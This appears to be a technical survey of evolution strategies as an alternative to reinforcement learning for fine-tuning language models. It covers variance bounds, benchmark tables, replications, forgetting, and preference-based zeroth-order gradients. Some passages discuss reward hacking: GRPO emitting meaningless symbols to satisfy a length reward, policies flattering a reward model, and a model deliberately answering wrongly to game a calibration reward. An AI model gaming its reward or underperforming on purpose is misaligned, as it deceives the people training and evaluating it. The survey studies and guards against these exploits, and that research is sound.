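The variance of a policy gradient tends to grow with response length, because every sampled token adds noise. Evolution strategies can avoid token sampling by always choosing the most probable token, so that a single draw of $\varepsilon$ determines the whole response. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected squared norm of a one-sample estimate is at most $d/\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. This bound doesn't depend on response length. Length may still matter indirectly, since a small change in the weights can change an early token and everything after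 it.

The drawback is the factor $d$, because a noise vector has billions of components and only its projection onto the gradient is informative. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, in which the complexity of exploring in weight space grows with the square of the number of weights. The complexity of exploring through actions grows with the fourth power of the episode length but doesn't depend on the size of the network. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more perturbations per update for networks with at most a few million weights. Researchers didn't expect a similar method to work on a language model with a practical number of perturbations.

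### Thirty perturbations

Qiu and colleagues used 30 perturbations per update. They trained all the weights of seven models on the Countdown number puzzle for 500 updates, with the same noise scale (0.001) and step size (0.0005) throughout. To save memory, they stored only the random seed of each perturbation and regenerated the noise layer by layer. All methods used the same total number of scored responses. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

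| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

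In most cases, evolution strategies matched the reinforcement-learning methods with less than a fifth as many scored responses. Earlier work with 10,000 perturbations per update had found evolution strategies less sample-efficient than reinforcement learning, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that their use of fewer perturbations may explain the difference. They argue that the method suits tasks with delayed rewards because it needs only one score for each complete response.

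They also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer briefly, rewarding it only for how close its answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did, even with no KL penalty. In runs without hacking, the best GRPO setting reached a reward of 0.911 at a KL divergence of 1.59 from the starting model, and evolution strategies reached 0.919 at a divergence of 0.81.

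Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons. Sampling at every token gives a policy many chances to find an exploit by chance, and an exploit that works only at one setting of the weights scores badly after smoothing. But the experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, and the reward was a formula based on length. Smoothing should help much less against an exploit that survives small changes in the weights. For example, if a reward model gives high scores to flattery, a policy that flatters will still score well after its weights are slightly perturbed.

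Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) had to prevent such an exploit in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, where they used evolution strategies to train models to predict whether their own answers were correct. If only accurate predictions were rewarded, a model could earn the reward by deliberately answering wrongly and always reporting that it didn't know. They therefore also rewarded correct answers, so that when a model said it didn't know, a wrong answer earned no more than a correct one.

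### Why so few perturbations can be enough

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, who include several of the same researchers, split the update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If the reward is locally linear, a perturbation's normalized reward equals its component $u$ along the gradient, and $u^2$ averages to 1. The update therefore moves a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient on average, whatever the number of perturbations. The sideways parts are independent and partly cancel, leaving a length of

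$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}.$$

With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, this is about $15{,}000\,\alpha$. The model moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of progress.

That is harmless if the reward hardly changes in those directions. Let $g$ be the gradient and $Q$ the matrix of downward curvatures. The expected gain from one update is approximately

$$\alpha\,k\,\|g\| \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\text{tr}(Q),$$

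where $k$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the rewards track the gradient, and $\text{tr}(Q)$ adds up the curvature over all directions. The number of perturbations affects only the second term. Suppose that the first term is 0.010 and the second is $0.06/N$. Five perturbations then lower the reward by 0.002, 30 raise it by 0.008, and 300 raise it by 0.0098. When Dailey and colleagues measured single updates on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain leveled off at about 30 perturbations.

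The same analysis explains how a model could keep improving even when all 30 of its perturbed copies scored worse than it did, as often happened partway through training. In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise vectors have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers the perturbed models' rewards by similar amounts. Subtracting the mean reward removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to direction. The researchers tested 300 directions at several distances and found that the rewards at small and large distances were correlated. With less noise, more perturbed models beat the original, but training was slower because erratic jumps obscured the small differences in reward.

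Qiu and colleagues had suggested another reason, based on *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). That paper showed that adjusting a small number of well-chosen combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting all of them. This fits the curvature account, since both imply that changing the weights in most directions has little effect on a given task.

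Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that good models are also common near the starting point. The share of random perturbations that improved a task rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They then tried 5,000 random perturbations, without any updates, and let the best 50 vote on each answer. With equal training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, though every answer required running 50 models. Part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The abundance of good models nearby can explain early progress, but not the later stage, where Dailey and colleagues found no such models.

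The number 30 also depends on the starting model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining a model from scratch with this kind of method needs large populations.

### Replications

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran Qiu and colleagues' code on two small models and four tasks in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. GRPO scored higher than evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about three or four points. The table compares the two teams' Countdown results, in percent.

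| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

In the Llama row, evolution strategies did about equally well in both studies, but GRPO scored nearly three times as high in the second. The evaluations differ somewhat, since Abdi and colleagues report peak validation accuracy. Still, the original GRPO baselines were probably weak, even though Qiu and colleagues tried four settings for each model.

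The replication also found forgetting. The Qwen model had almost stopped improving at Countdown after 200 updates, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling, eventually to about 10 percent below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, traced the drift to the sideways noise. If the sideways steps are independent, their squared lengths add up, and after $T$ updates the weights have moved a distance of about

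$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d\,T}{N}}.$$

Their model had about 4 billion weights, and they used $\alpha = 0.00075$, 30 perturbations and 100 updates per task. The formula gives a distance of 86.6 between the weights before and after one task, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the weights by 1.0.

When each task was trained separately, evolution strategies with 300 updates beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four tasks. When the tasks were trained in sequence, though, that many updates damaged the earlier skills. With 100 updates per task, the model retained more of those skills, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while it rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Hoy and colleagues confirmed the lower KL divergence on the first task, but training on mathematics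 then shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. These shifts varied a lot between runs.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, August 2026), a study of solution coverage from the group behind the original result, makes a narrower claim. It measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. The first model's pass@k is 60 percent for every $k$. The second's is 50 percent for one attempt, 75 percent for two and 99.6 percent for eight.

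On school mathematics, with six models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning when models had two attempts at each problem, and did better with more attempts. With many attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5 models outperformed their reinforcement-learning versions but not those trained with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies also had the advantage with models of up to 32 billion weights, where the comparison used public checkpoints trained by other teams. All of these tests were on mathematics. Solving a problem in at least one of several attempts is most useful when a checker can pick out the correct answer, and with preferences a fallible reward model would have to make that choice.

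### Learned preference rewards

The closest evidence on preferences comes from *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which perturbs far fewer numbers. It first trains small LoRA matrices on examples, then freezes everything except the matrices' singular values, which set how strongly each matrix acts along its fixed directions. A model with 7 billion weights has only about 1,800 of these values.

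When a Mistral model was trained on the HH dialogue data with a learned reward model, ESSA reached a higher reward than GRPO applied to LoRA matrices. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, preferred each method's answers in 12 percent of comparisons and called the other 76 percent ties. ESSA's higher reward therefore didn't produce answers that this judge found better.

Because ESSA runs models only forward, it could also store each weight in 4 bits, which let one GPU hold a model with 72 billion weights. On mathematics with 128 GPUs, ESSA reached a target accuracy 7.8 times as fast as GRPO. But it can need many more rewards. On one instruction-following task, it used 1.76 million, compared with about 123,000 for GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues warn that a reward model that takes a lot of compute could cancel the gain in speed.

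### Asking judges to compare two policies

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, remove the reward model. DPO does so too, but its formula for the best policy holds only when the environment responds predictably. Their method, ZPG, needs only comparisons between the current policy and a slightly altered one. Each update has five steps:

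1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and create a second policy with weights $\theta+\mu v$.
2. Sample $N$ responses from each policy and pair them up.
3. Show every pair to $M$ judges and record the fraction $p_n$ who prefer the perturbed policy's response.
4. Convert each fraction into a reward difference and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $(d/\mu)\,v$ and take a step in that direction.

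The conversion inverts the assumed preference model. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, so the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)v.$$

The average in parentheses estimates how much the expected reward changes between the two policies. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the slope along $v$. The factor $d$ is there because a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient.

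Suppose a policy has two weights, and we perturb them in the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ with step size $\mu = 0.1$. In three pairs of responses, 70, 60 and 40 percent of the judges prefer the perturbed policy's response. The log-odds are 0.85, 0.41 and −0.41, which average 0.28. Multiplying this average by the number of weights over the step size, $2/0.1 = 20$, gives 5.6. The gradient estimate is $5.6v$, or about $(3.4, 4.5)$.

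Each fraction has to be converted to log-odds before averaging. If two pairs have true reward differences of 3 and −1, the average is 1. The corresponding preference rates, 95 and 27 percent, average 61 percent, which has log-odds of only 0.45. A single judge per pair isn't enough, because the fraction would be 0 or 1 and its log-odds infinite. If rewards lie between 0 and $H$, the true preference rate must lie between the rates for reward differences of $-H$ and $H$. ZPG prevents infinite values by moving any fraction outside that range to the nearest limit.

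Some bias remains, since the log-odds of a noisy fraction are not correct on average. This bias shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt M$, but step 5 multiplies it by $d/\mu$. A very small perturbation, which would normally give the most accurate slope, therefore makes the estimate worse. Zhang and Ying prove that with a moderate $\mu$, after $T$ updates, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order

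$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M} + \frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt N}.$$

The three terms come from the limited numbers of updates, judges per pair, and pairs. The guarantee is only that the gradient becomes small, so the policy may not be the best one available.

To push every term below $\epsilon$, $T$ must grow as $Hd/\epsilon$, $M$ as $d^4/\epsilon^2$ and $N$ as $H^2d^3/\epsilon^2$, leaving out logarithms. The total number of human judgments is the product:

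$$TMN \sim \frac{d^8H^3}{\epsilon^5}.$$

Doubling the number of weights multiplies this by 256. For 7 billion weights, $d^8$ alone is about $6\times10^{78}$. The formula is a worst-case upper bound, and the success of 30 perturbations suggests that language models are far easier than the worst case. But even Dailey and colleagues had to score 12 million answers in one run (800 puzzles × 30 perturbations × 500 updates), which is too many for human judges.

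Zhang and Ying tested ZPG with simulated judges on a small grid world where the agent's moves sometimes went the wrong way. ZPG earned an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for offline DPO, each with a margin of 0.09. Every update used a million judgments, from 1,000 judges on each of 1,000 pairs.
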